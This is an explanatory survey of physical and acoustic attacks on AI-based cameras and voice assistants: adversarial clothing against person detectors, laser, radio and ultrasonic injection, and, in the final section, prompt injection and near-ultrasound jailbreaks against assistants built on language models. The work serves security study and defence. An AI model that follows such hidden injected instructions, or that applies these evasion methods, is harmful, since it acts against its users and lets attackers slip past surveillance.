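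In simulation, training the detector on near-infrared pictures made the attacks more successful. The best pattern's success rate rose from 56% to 94%, and the success rate of making the whole body dark rose from under 1% to 76%. The training footage showed only 13 people, so the cause may be too little variety in their clothing. A manufacturer would need training footage with many more people and fabrics.

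### Coats that change a person's heat pattern

Early thermal attacks used small light bulbs on a piece of cardboard, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023). In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that clothing with a computed pattern of insulation lowered a detector's average precision, a summary measure of its accuracy, by 64.6%, compared with only 22.8% for fully insulated clothing. A uniformly cool body probably still has a recognisable human outline, which the pattern breaks up.

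That pattern was on the outside of the clothes and looked strange. In a later study from the same group at Tsinghua University, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) hid the insulation inside an ordinary coat. They built a 3D model of a clothed person from real thermal photographs. A program then moved and turned 36 virtual squares on the coat to minimise the YOLOv9 detector's score from all sides, averaging over random conditions as designers of printed patterns do. In the real coat, the squares were aerogel, a very light insulator that keeps body heat from warming the fabric in front of it.

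The main test used 6,000 images of volunteers turning on the spot three, five or seven metres from a thermal camera. The detector missed people wearing the computed pattern in 80.1% of images indoors and 76.9% outdoors. The rates were 26.5% and 23.0% for randomly placed squares, and 7.1% and 8.4% for ordinary coats. The arrangement of the squares therefore matters much more than the insulation alone.

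The coat's success rate fell quickly beyond eight metres. It also dropped from 81% to 61% when a standing wearer crossed their arms, because the arms covered the squares on the chest. Above about 30 °C, the squares become nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades.

The team also had full access to YOLOv9. The same coat succeeded only 19% of the time against DINO, a detector of a different design. A second coat, designed to fool three detectors at once, succeeded 57% of the time against DINO, but one of the three was closely related to DINO. An attacker who knows nothing about the camera's detector may do worse.

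Defending the detector was also difficult. Training it on examples of the pattern only reduced the attack's success rate in simulation from 86% to 75%. Adding more examples lowered the detector's precision on ordinary images by over 10%, a large loss for a camera that rarely sees such coats.

### Clothing for both kinds of camera

A system that combines visible and thermal cameras forces the attacker to solve both problems with the same garment. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, divided a shirt and trousers into small squares of either printed fabric or aluminium film. The choice fixes how each square *i* looks to both cameras:

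$$X_i = p_i\,[\text{any printed colour},\ \text{body heat}] + (1-p_i)\,[\text{colour of film},\ \text{heat of film}]$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The program cannot set colour and heat independently, so in each round it adjusts the colours of a random 70% of the squares while holding their material fixed, and reselects the material of the rest.

A phone and a thermal camera captured five volunteers wearing the clothes, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. Three detectors that combine the phone and thermal images missed the wearer in 73.5% to 79.2% of 5,220 image pairs. But they also missed people in ordinary clothes 15% to 20% of the time, so the pattern itself added roughly 57 to 64 percentage points. In simulation, its success rate had been almost 100%.

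The team also tested separate visible and thermal detectors, which missed the wearer 61.2% and 64.4% of the time. If either detector can raise the alarm, the wearer has to evade both at once, which could happen anywhere from 26% to 61% of the time given these two miss rates.

How a system combined its sensors greatly affected whether a pattern hid its wearer. In simulation, patterns computed against detectors that merge sensor data hid the wearer from a pair of separate detectors at most 1% of the time. A pattern computed against every arrangement, including that pair, succeeded 96% of the time. Keeping the arrangement secret therefore helps only against attackers who prepare for the wrong one.

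Some clothing lets the wearer choose when to hide. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, covered a printed pattern with black dye that turns clear at about 30 °C. The shirt looks plain until the wearer switches on battery-powered heating pads. The pattern then appears within 50 seconds, and the pads show up as a warm shape on a thermal camera.

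The team reports success above 80% in physical tests, but shows the effects of distance and angle with example pictures instead of counts. In those examples, the shirt worked up to 30 metres away and within a 35-degree range of viewing angles. Beyond 30 metres, only the thermal part still worked. The evidence for the printed part is weaker. In simulations using one standard set of photographs, its success rate against four detectors ranged from 38% to 54%. Hot weather could also clear the dye and reveal the pattern when the wearer doesn't want it. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn camera testers that a system can look reliable while such a garment is switched off and fail once the wearer turns it on.

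### Lamps, lasers and sound

An infrared lamp can overwhelm the sensor directly. Pixels that receive too much light record white, and the camera may darken the rest of the picture to compensate. At night, the camera moves aside the filter that would otherwise block infrared light. Niu and colleagues mention earlier devices, worn on the face, that used near-infrared light to hide the face from cameras. The lamp has to be bright enough to have this effect at the camera's distance, and hiding a whole body would take many lamps. Passers-by see nothing unusual, but the glare is visible in the recording.

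A laser works from further away, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to keep the beam on a small lens. A powerful laser can permanently damage the sensor. Most cameras expose the picture row by row, so a rapidly flickering laser brightens some rows and not others, which leaves coloured stripes. *Rolling Colors* (2022) used this effect against traffic-light recognition, and *GhostShot* (2025) cites it among earlier attacks.

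Another of those attacks, *Poltergeist* (2021), used sound. Some cameras have a motion sensor that detects shaking, and they shift the lens or the picture to cancel it. Sound at the right pitch makes the sensor vibrate and register false movement. The camera then corrects for that movement and blurs a steady picture. The attacker has to find the right pitch for the sensor and make the sound loud enough when it reaches the camera. The attack also needs a camera with this kind of stabilisation, which wall-mounted cameras have little need for.

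### Radio interference

The cable between a camera's sensor and its processor can act as an antenna. A strong radio signal can then change some of the bits passing through it, as *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) explains. According to *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024), many cameras detect the damaged row of pixels, discard it and move the next row up. But rows alternate between green-red and blue-green pixels, so after the shift the processor treats blue values as green and green values as red. This continues until the camera discards another row, leaving a band of false colour across the picture. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) showed that such bands can make a model miss objects, detect ones that aren't there or mislabel them.

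Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, found a different effect, translucent rainbow stripes that appear without any lost rows. They filmed 93 street scenes shown on a screen, with an antenna about five centimetres from the camera's cable. A small YOLOv5 model found 72% of the objects without interference and 51% with it. Faster R-CNN, a much larger detector, fell only from 74.2% to 73.5%. Home cameras usually run small models, so the YOLOv5 result is more worrying for them. But the small model still found about half the objects, so this is an unreliable way to hide.

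Attackers have finer control over CCD sensors, which some professional cameras still use, than over the newer CMOS sensors in most consumer cameras. Interference with a CCD sensor can alter individual pixels and even insert a false object, the kind of manipulation that *GhostShot* explores.

Distance is the main obstacle to electromagnetic signal injection. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a three-watt signal left no visible stripes from 20 centimetres away. They mention attacks from ten metres, but that figure comes from research on electric-car charging. As a rule of thumb, doubling the distance takes four times the power. A signal that needs three watts at 15 centimetres would need about 1,200 watts at three metres, though an antenna that concentrates the signal in one direction would need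 less. Radio waves pass through many walls and can disturb several cameras at once, but for someone within arm's reach of a doorbell camera, covering the lens is easier.

### What sensor fixes leave open

Moving the infrared LEDs away from the lens would stop reflective tape from shining back into it, but dark tape would still look dark. Niu and colleagues point out that moving the LEDs also takes more space and can cause obstructions. A narrow optical filter that admits only the wavelength of the camera's own LEDs would keep out most other light at night, but not light from an attacker's lamp of the same wavelength.

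Metal shielding reduces the radio energy that reaches the wiring. Manufacturers already shield electronics to meet interference standards, but those standards address accidental interference, and Zhang and colleagues report that compliant devices remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Shortening the cable may not help, since in their tests a one-metre cable picked up less interference than a 30-centimetre one. *SoK* (2026), a review of deliberate electromagnetic interference, calls for theory to replace finding vulnerable devices one at a time. Until such theory exists, manufacturers have to test each design.

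The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues offers an alarm instead. Many sensors have a few columns of pixels under a permanent cover, which the camera uses to measure what "black" looks like. No scene can brighten them, so a high reading suggests interference. If normal noise stays below a level *x* with probability *N*(*x*), the alarm level is θ and the attack adds δ to each reading, the chance of slipping past in *r* rows is:

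$$\big(N(\theta-\delta)\big)^r$$

If an attack has a 90% chance of escaping notice in each row, and the rows are independent, an attack that affects 100 rows would escape notice about three times in 100,000.

On one sensor, the method missed 2.7% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 2.7% of normal ones. At 30 frames a second, that is about 49 false alarms a minute, so the camera would have to wait for several suspicious frames before alerting anyone. The team calculates that an attacker has almost no chance of escaping detection for 30 frames in a row, but this assumes that successive frames are independent, and, as with printed patterns, they are not. The tests used ordinary pixels covered with opaque material because most commercial sensors don't give users access to the built-in black ones. Manufacturers would therefore have to add the check. It would alert the owner to interference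 but would not restore the picture.

A more general tamper alarm compares the picture with the camera's usual view and reports sudden glare, blur or darkness. It could catch a lamp, a laser or a hand over the lens, but car headlights and fog could also set it off. An aerogel coat would not trigger the alarm because the picture looks normal apart from the person in it. If only one of a pair of visible and thermal detectors finds a person, that could be a clue, but some clothing may fool both.

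Cameras with less common sensors can also be attacked. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, and in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) computed black-and-white clothing patterns to hide people from detectors that use them. In simulation, the best pattern hid the wearer for the entire movement sequence in 63.1% of cases when the detector's confidence threshold was 0.25. This fell to 29.8% at a threshold of 0.1 and 1.4% at 0.01, but a threshold as low as 0.01 would normally cause many more false alarms.

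## Voice commands that people cannot hear or recognise

Many microphones pick up sound too high for people to hear, so an attacker can give a voice assistant a command without anyone in the room noticing. Other attackers use commands that people hear but mistake for music or ordinary speech.

A false command works only if both the wake-word detector and the speech recogniser accept it. The attacker also has to keep the owner from noticing the device's reply, for example by first telling the device to lower its volume.

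### Why a microphone registers ultrasound

People can hear sounds up to about 20,000 hertz (Hz), or vibrations per second, and higher-frequency sound is called ultrasound. The microphone in most phones and smart speakers is a chip with a thin membrane that bends as the air pressure changes. An amplifier strengthens the microphone's signal, and then a filter removes frequencies above the audible range.

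The filter ought to make ultrasound harmless, but it comes too late in the chain. The membrane and the amplifier do not respond in exact proportion to the sound *s* that reaches them:

$$\text{output} = k_1 s + k_2 s^2 + \dots$$

Here *k<sub>1</sub>* is the normal amplification, and *k<sub>2</sub>*, which is much smaller, measures the distortion. The squared term distorts ordinary speech only slightly, but with ultrasound it can create new frequencies low enough to pass the filter.

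Suppose a speaker plays two equally loud tones at 25,000 and 25,400 Hz. If *a* = 2π · 25,000*t* and *b* = 2π · 25,400*t*, squaring their sum gives:

$$(\cos a + \cos b)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2a + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2b + \cos(a+b) + \cos(b-a)$$

The three middle terms are tones at 50,000, 50,800 and 50,400 Hz, and the filter removes them along with the two original tones. The last term is a tone at 400 Hz, the difference between the two original frequencies. This tone, close to the G above middle C, passes the filter because it is within the range of speech. No one in the room hears it, because it exists only as a voltage inside the device. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes an early experiment that used pairs of ultrasonic tones to make microphones record sounds that nobody could hear.

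To send words, the attacker varies the loudness of one ultrasonic tone, the carrier, in step with a recorded command *m*. If the carrier has the frequency *f<sub>c</sub>*, the sound and what remains of its square after the filter are:

$$s = (1+m)\cos(2\pi f_c t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{k_2}{2}\,(1 + 2m + m^2)$$

The 2*m* term is the spoken command, and the *m*² term is a distortion that some defences look for. The squaring also limits the range, because halving the strength of the ultrasound at the microphone cuts the strength of the command to a quarter. In open air, sound pressure halves with each doubling of distance, and air absorbs ultrasound more strongly than audible sound.

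### Ultrasound through the air

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent inaudible voice commands to 16 kinds of product, including phones, laptops, an Amazon Echo and a car. They used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker that produced about 125 decibels at 10 centimetres. Nearly every device obeyed, but at very different distances. An iPhone 4s recognised commands from 175 centimetres and the Echo from 165, while an iPhone 6s had to be within 4 centimetres. All the iPhones ran Siri, so the team attributed the differences mainly to the microphones and circuits.

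Success also depended on background noise. A command to turn on airplane mode worked on an Apple Watch every time amid office noise, but only 30% of the time amid street noise. Long commands failed more often than short ones because the recogniser had more words to get wrong. The same problem would hinder anyone sending long instructions to an assistant built on a language model. A portable version of the attack, made from a phone and less than $3 of extra parts, worked from up to 27 centimetres away.

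Song and Mittal at Princeton worked on the same idea at the same time. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports that their attack worked every time on an Android phone at three metres and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at two metres.

Raising the power of an ultrasonic speaker extends the attack's range, but at high enough power the speaker's own distortion makes the command audible. Roy and colleagues reduced this audible leakage in 2018 by spreading the command's frequencies over an array of speakers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* gives their range as 7.6 metres with a six-watt source. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *METAGUARDIAN*, cite 19.8 metres for a 2019 version of DolphinAttack. They also note that these attacks usually need conspicuous equipment, such as speaker arrays and power supplies.

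NUIT (Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan), which Xia, Chen and Xu published in 2023, avoids that problem by using the victim's own speaker. Ordinary speakers reproduce true ultrasound poorly, so NUIT uses frequencies just below 20,000 Hz. Ning and colleagues, who reproduced the attack at 18,000 Hz, give its success rate as over 80% at 3.8 metres. An attacker could put such a command in an online video without being near the house.

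Zhang and colleagues had avoided this band because children can hear it. They also expected it to fail because the microphone's filter does not remove a carrier below 20,000 Hz, which would then spoil the recording. NUIT's success rate suggests that attackers can get around this filtering problem, but teenagers in the room might still notice a whine that older people miss.

### Ultrasound through a tabletop

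Objects between the speaker and the device weaken ultrasound in air. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent it through a table instead. They put a phone on the table and fixed a small disc to the underside. The disc costs about $5 and vibrates when it receives a changing voltage. The vibration travelled through the tabletop and the phone's body to the microphone. This attack still worked when the team blocked the microphone's opening with cotton and tape, which stopped the attack through the air.

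The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones, failing only on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+. To check whether software had protected the Samsung, the team installed the same operating system on it and on a vulnerable Xiaomi phone. The attack still worked only on the Xiaomi, so the Samsung's body probably damped the vibration.

How much of the vibration enters the phone depends on how well the two materials match. If *Z<sub>t</sub>* and *Z<sub>d</sub>* are the acoustic impedances of the table and the device, roughly how strongly each material resists being set in motion by sound, the share of the wave's energy that crosses the boundary is:

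$$T = \frac{4 Z_t Z_d}{(Z_t + Z_d)^2}$$

All the energy passes between two identical materials. The team calculated that a glass phone receives at least 94% of the energy from a glass table but only 31% to 46% from fibreboard. The attack's range followed the same pattern. It worked along the full 85 centimetres of a glass table, reached 42 to 50 centimetres on fibreboard and failed on polyethylene, a plastic.

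The longest range, 9.1 metres, was on a thin strip of aluminium about 15 centimetres wide. A narrow strip guides the vibration along its length, but on a real tabletop it spreads in all directions, so this figure is little help in estimating the range on furniture.

Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table to pick up the assistant's replies at a volume too low for the owner to notice, which let them hold a conversation with the assistant. In demonstrations, they had it read out a passcode from a text message and made a fraudulent call in a synthetic copy of the owner's voice. The attacker has to plant the equipment beforehand and wait for someone to put a phone down on the right table, which is more plausible for a colleague or an abusive partner than for a burglar.

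Solid materials also distort the command. In a thin plate, the speed of a bending wave grows roughly with the square root of its frequency, so the different frequencies in a word arrive at slightly different times. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this in advance. The equipment estimates the phone's position from the sound of someone putting it down on the table. A model then generates the command in a copy of the owner's voice, based on about five seconds of recorded speech, and alters it to cancel most of the table's distortion.

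Liu's team tested six phones, from the old Galaxy S6 to the Galaxy S24 and Huawei's Mate X6. Their attack woke the assistant at a median rate of at least 89.8% on every phone, compared with at most 74% for the team's reproduction of SurfingAttack. The distance at which half the commands succeeded ranged from 113 to 158 centimetres across five table materials, compared with 45 to 110 for SurfingAttack.

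Part of that advantage may not carry over to an unfamiliar table, because the model was trained on recordings made through the same materials. Thicker wood also reduced the success rate, which at the higher of two voltages fell from 84% through a 10-millimetre board to about 33% through a 20-millimetre one. Many wooden tables are at least 20 millimetres thick.

### Laser light on the microphone

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found that microphones also respond to light. If a laser beam's brightness follows the waveform of a spoken command, the microphone produces a matching voltage. The attack does not need the squared term, because the beam's brightness already varies at speech frequencies.

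The team opened a microphone to find out why. The signal was strongest when the beam hit the chip that processes the membrane's movement, because light generates a current in such chips. Covering the chip with opaque resin removed that signal, but a beam on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate.

An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row. The table shows some of the results. A plus sign means that the attack still worked at the end of the corridor. The weak laser was tested in a 110-metre corridor and the strong one in a 50-metre corridor.

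| Device | Least power needed at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW, a legal laser pointer | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home speaker | 0.5 mW | 110+ m | 50+ m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | 110+ m | 50+ m |
| Nest Cam IQ security camera | 9 mW | Not tested | 50+ m |
| Google Home Mini speaker | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
| iPad, sixth generation | 27 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
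| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

In these tests, the microphone faced the beam. In a more realistic trial, the team aimed a five-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home standing upright on an office windowsill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, although wind made the beam wobble.

The attacker needs a clear view of the device and, at long range, a telephoto lens and a steady tripod to hit the microphone's tiny opening with the laser. A modified laser flashlight with a wide beam made aiming easier but reached only about ten metres. The owner might notice the spot of light. An infrared laser would be invisible, but for eye safety the team tried one only at 30 centimetres.

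Once the signal got through, the assistants' identity checks offered little protection. In these tests, smart speakers obeyed voices they had never heard, even for sensitive commands such as unlocking a door. The phones and tablets checked the voice only for the wake word. For one owner's voice, the team found that an online text-to-speech service with 18 English voices had a close enough match to pass this check on every phone and tablet. Zhang's team similarly found in 2017 that 35 of 89 synthetic voices woke a Siri that had learned a different one.

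### Commands hidden in music and speech

Some attackers let people hear the sound but disguise the words. Early versions garbled a command until people could not understand it, although the noise itself was conspicuous. CommanderSong, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2018, hides commands in songs. Such attacks treat the song as the original input *x* and search for a small addition *d* that makes the recogniser *f* write out the attacker's text *t*:

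$$\min_{d}\; L\big(f(x+d),\, t\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

This is the same calculation as for altering a picture to produce a chosen wrong answer, but with a different loss *L*, because the words of a command can fall at many points in a recording. A common choice of loss, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the text with the sound. The limit ε keeps the added sound quiet enough for listeners to take it for part of the music or a slightly poor recording. To work when played through a loudspeaker in a room, the added sound also has to be effective despite echoes and background noise, just as a printed pattern has to work from several angles.

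VRIFLE (2023) adds an inaudible signal while the user is speaking, so the assistant receives a different command from the one the user gave. The attacker does not know in advance what the user will say or exactly when, so the signal has to work with many sentences and starting times.

Added sound computed on a public speech model often fails on a commercial assistant. The two systems may divide sound into different units, suppress noise differently and have been trained on different recordings, and the assistant may check the wake word with a separate model. The attacker's goal is also harder than hiding from a camera, because the speech recogniser has to produce one particular sentence out of many possible ones. For example, if a command consists of 12 sounds and each has an independent 90% chance of carrying over to the other model, all 12 would carry over only 28% of the time.

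Ning and colleagues list CommanderSong as compatible with only one of their nine test devices, an iPhone running software from the Chinese company iFlytek instead of Siri. Later attacks target commercial systems whose internals the attacker cannot see, and they work on more devices. Devil's Whisper (2020) is compatible with four of the nine, including an Echo Dot and a HomePod mini, and reportedly succeeds 90% of the time at two metres. KENKU (2023) and ALIF (2024) reach 70% and 86%, but at only 30 centimetres.

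### Filters, checks and covers

Few defences work against all of these attacks. In the table, "probably" marks a conclusion based on how the defence works rather than on a conclusive test.

| Defence | Ultrasound through air | Ultrasound through a table | Laser | Disguised audible command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone that rejects ultrasound | Blocks it | Probably blocks it | Misses it | Misses it |
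| Search for traces of ultrasound in the recording | Detects it on familiar microphones | Probably detects it | Probably misses it | Misses it |
| Comparison of several microphones | Detects it | Untested | Probably detects a narrow beam but not a wide one | Probably misses it |
| Check for a live speaker | Detects it | Probably detects it | Probably detects it | Probably misses changes to a live user's speech |
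| Ultrasonic jamming | Blocks over 98% | Blocks over 98% | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| MetaGuardian cover | Blocks over 93% | Probably misses it | Blocks the light | Blocks over 97% |

A filter has to act before the distortion happens, so it is best placed in the microphone. The iPhone 6 Plus shows that this is possible. In the DolphinAttack tests, it woke only when the speaker was two centimetres away and then recognised no commands. The newer iPhone 7 Plus carried out commands from 18 centimetres away, so the earlier phone's resistance may have been an unintended effect of its design. Owners cannot add such a filter because the microphone is usually part of a sealed chip.

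Software can instead check for the *m*² term left over from the squaring. Because a square is never negative, this term makes the waveform lopsided. It also adds a low-frequency rumble that follows the loudness of the speech. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the differences between normal and ultrasonic recordings. It sorted all 14 test recordings correctly, but the test was very small and used synthetic voices saying a single phrase.

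The traces also vary from one microphone to another. Ning and colleagues recorded the same command on several devices and measured three features that an earlier detector uses. One feature, lopsidedness, differed by 81% between devices. As a result, the detector accepted attacks on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro as genuine speech. A manufacturer could calibrate the detector for each model, but an outside developer would find this much harder.

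Most smart speakers have several microphones. A voice reaches all of them at slightly different times, while a narrow laser beam reaches only one. In 2020, Sugawara and colleagues found that the devices they tested obeyed commands received by only one microphone. Requiring similar signals from the other microphones would stop a single narrow beam, but the wide flashlight beam covered the whole device. EarArray (2021) uses differences between microphones to detect ultrasound. A song from a nearby speaker reaches every microphone as ordinary sound, so comparing their signals would give no reason to reject it.

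A live-speaker check tests whether a person is talking, regardless of how the voice sounds. VocalPrint (2020) uses a type of radar to detect vibrations in the throat, and another system uses a microphone worn against the throat. Ning and colleagues report that both succeed more than 90% of the time. But they need extra equipment that few people would want at home. They might also accept speech altered by VRIFLE, because a live person is talking.

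Asking the user a random question is simpler. It could stop an attacker who sends commands by laser and cannot hear the question through a closed window, but not one who has hidden a microphone under the table. A spoken confirmation code can also stop a false command if the attacker has not overheard the code.

Liu and colleagues propose jamming ultrasonic commands with a faint 18,000 Hz signal from the phone's own speaker. When a command arrives, distortion in the microphone mixes it with the signal and garbles it, while normal speech gets through. In tests at 50 centimetres, this blocked more than 98% of attempts with DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and the team's own attack, whatever their carrier frequency or timing. But the speaker has to run all the time, and some children may hear the signal. The jamming also depends on an ultrasonic carrier, which attacks using lasers or disguised songs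 do not have.

### What the MetaGuardian cover blocks

MetaGuardian is a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over a microphone and needs no power. It contains small cavities that absorb ultrasound at their resonant frequency:

$$f_0 = \frac{v}{4(h+r)}$$

Here *v* is the speed of sound, 343 metres per second, *h* is the cavity's depth and *r* is the radius of its neck. To absorb 25,000 Hz, *h* and *r* must total about 3.4 millimetres. One cavity covers a band only 1,000 to 2,000 Hz wide, so covering 16,000 to 40,000 Hz would take about 13 cavities. The designers needed only three because they placed them a tenth of a millimetre apart, so that they affect one another.

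A coiled channel in the cover disrupts disguised commands by strongly amplifying sound between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz. These attacks usually hide most of their added sound in this band, so the amplification distorts it. Normal speech depends less on this band. Nine devices fitted with the cover understood every ordinary command from 20 volunteers.

Ning and colleagues tried each attack 30 times. With the cover on, no ultrasonic or disguised command succeeded at the distances where these attacks are known to work. At closer range, the cover stopped more than 93% of ultrasonic commands at 50 centimetres and more than 97% of disguised commands at 10 centimetres. However, an attack that failed all 30 times could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. Some attempts would also have failed without the cover, because one of the ultrasonic attacks works only half the time at its maximum range.

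The laser test was more limited. The team shone a 60-milliwatt laser at the cover from five angles and measured no light behind it, but did not try to send a command.

The designers acknowledge that the cover does not stop electromagnetic interference, which does not rely on sound, or attacks that switch between frequencies. The cover could also disrupt features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. SurfingAttack would probably still work, since it worked even with the microphone's opening blocked. Because the cover always changes sound in the same way, an attacker who owns one could account for its effect when computing a disguised command. The phone version is 40 millimetres wide and 15 millimetres thick, which is bulky for something attached to the end of a phone.

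### Recent phones and speakers

Tests from 2025 suggest that manufacturers have not blocked ultrasonic attacks. Ning and colleagues list all nine of their devices as vulnerable to DolphinAttack, NUIT and the speaker-array attack, including the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot. Liu and colleagues' attack through the table worked on two phones from 2024. The evidence on laser attacks is older, because Sugawara and colleagues tested products from 2019 and earlier.

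Owners of smart speakers can hardly add software protection, because Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei restrict access to the audio their speakers record. Some simple precautions help, though. A speaker that is not visible from a window is safe from a laser outside. The right tablecloth under a phone can stop SurfingAttack. In Yan and colleagues' test, a tablecloth with a plastic front and a non-woven backing blocked every command, while a plain polyester one let 95% through.

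## Hidden instructions to assistants built on language models

Older voice assistants choose from a fixed list of commands, so an attacker with an ultrasonic speaker or a laser has to imitate the owner giving one of those commands. Assistants built on large language models accept requests in any wording. They also read messages and calendars, remember earlier conversations and operate other devices. These abilities expose them to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads or hears, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

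Hidden instructions can be placed in sound, such as a recording the user asks about, or in text, such as a calendar invitation. The evidence for text attacks is stronger, because researchers have used them to open windows and turn on a boiler through Google's Gemini app. The main tests with sound used models that were not part of a finished home device.

### Why outside text can act as an instruction

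When a user asked an older assistant to read the calendar, the software matched the request to a command and read out the entries. An entry titled "open the window" was just another title. In a newer assistant, the title and the request can enter the same language model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model writes its answer by repeatedly computing the probability of the next token from all the tokens before it:

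$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

The language model receives the maker's rules, the user's request and whatever the assistant has fetched as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate record of who wrote which part. A maker can add a label such as "the following is an email", but the label is also part of that sequence. It makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in the email, but the model may still do so.

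*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how hidden instructions work in Gemini. A central language model divides each request into tasks and hands them to agents for the calendar, email, home devices and the phone's apps. Each agent has its own tools, which are functions such as listing events or switching on a device. An agent's working text stays within that agent, but its output goes back to the central model. If the calendar agent returns a meeting title that contains instructions, those instructions reach the model that directs all the other agents.

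A jailbreak is a different attack, in which someone gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance to explain how to commit a crime. Developers train models to refuse such requests. That training may do little against prompt injection, because the injected instructions can be for things users request every day, such as opening a window or sending an email.

### Long instructions in near-ultrasound

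Earlier ultrasonic attacks struggled with long commands. Ling, Hu and colleagues largely overcame this in *Sirens' Whisper* (2026). They used frequencies from 17,000 to 22,000 Hz, which many ordinary loudspeakers can play, and relied on the same microphone distortion that turns ultrasound into speech. They measured how different devices and rooms alter such a signal, then adjusted it in advance to cancel most of the effect. Even with background noise of 50 to 60 decibels, the recogniser got only about 2 to 4% of words wrong.

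The team tested the channel with jailbreaks based on 50 requests that a model should refuse. A hi-fi loudspeaker played the signal, and an iPhone 14 Pro recorded it from a metre away. Three commercial text models received a transcript of the recording, while two audio-language models, which process sound directly, received the recording itself. Another AI model scored the answers. A non-refusal score of 0.94 means the target complied with 47 of the 50 requests.

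| Model | Input | Non-refusal, the team's jailbreaks | Non-refusal, best older jailbreak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The scores for the text models are the best of four versions of the attack, and on DeepSeek the weakest version scored only 0.56. The older methods, sent through the same sound channel, did slightly better on two of the models. The channel is therefore the more important result, because it can carry whatever wording works best at the time.

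Distance within a room had little effect. On Grok-4, the score was 0.78 at one metre and 0.76 at four, a difference of a single request. The score fell to 0.70 when the sound came from the side and to 0.68 when a cheaper phone made the recording. The test went no further than four metres, and the loudspeaker probably reproduced these frequencies better than a phone or small smart speaker would.

In a listening test, 32 people tried to tell background sound alone from the same sound with a hidden jailbreak. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background, which is no better than guessing. All of them were at least 21, so the test doesn't show whether children or teenagers would notice the jailbreak. The recordings also played at about 70 decibels, loud enough to mask a faint whine that someone might notice in a silent bedroom.

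Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it produced a forbidden answer, not an action, and they did not test it on an Alexa, Siri or Gemini device. A forbidden answer alone would not help a burglar. They expect the channel to work for commands too, which is plausible given the earlier ultrasonic attacks on commercial assistants. But even after the wake word, a real speaker's own language model would have to act on the instruction.

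Searching recordings for leftover near-ultrasound would be an unreliable defence. Of the three recording devices examined, only a Redmi Note 12 kept these frequencies. The iPhone and a Hikvision microphone filtered them out before any software could check for them.

### Sounds hidden in recordings and speech

Someone may ask an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting or identify a song without knowing that an attacker has altered the file. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested this on 13 audio-language models. The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

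$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[L\big(f(\hat{x}, c),\, t\big)\Big] \quad \text{with } \hat{x} \text{ sounding like } x$$

Here *x* is the original recording, *x̂* the altered one, *c* the user's request and *t* the response the attacker wants. Averaging over many requests helps the recording work on new ones, just as averaging over viewing angles helps a patterned shirt work from new angles. Recordings prepared for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the attacker's goal, while those prepared for many worked more than 77% of the time. The team disguised the changes as room echo, which people are used to hearing.

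Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% for different kinds of misbehaviour. About ten seconds of altered sound was enough in a short clip, but the unaltered sound in longer recordings weakened the effect. A 15-second altered passage succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% in a ten-minute one. Doubling the passage to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute rate to 89%.

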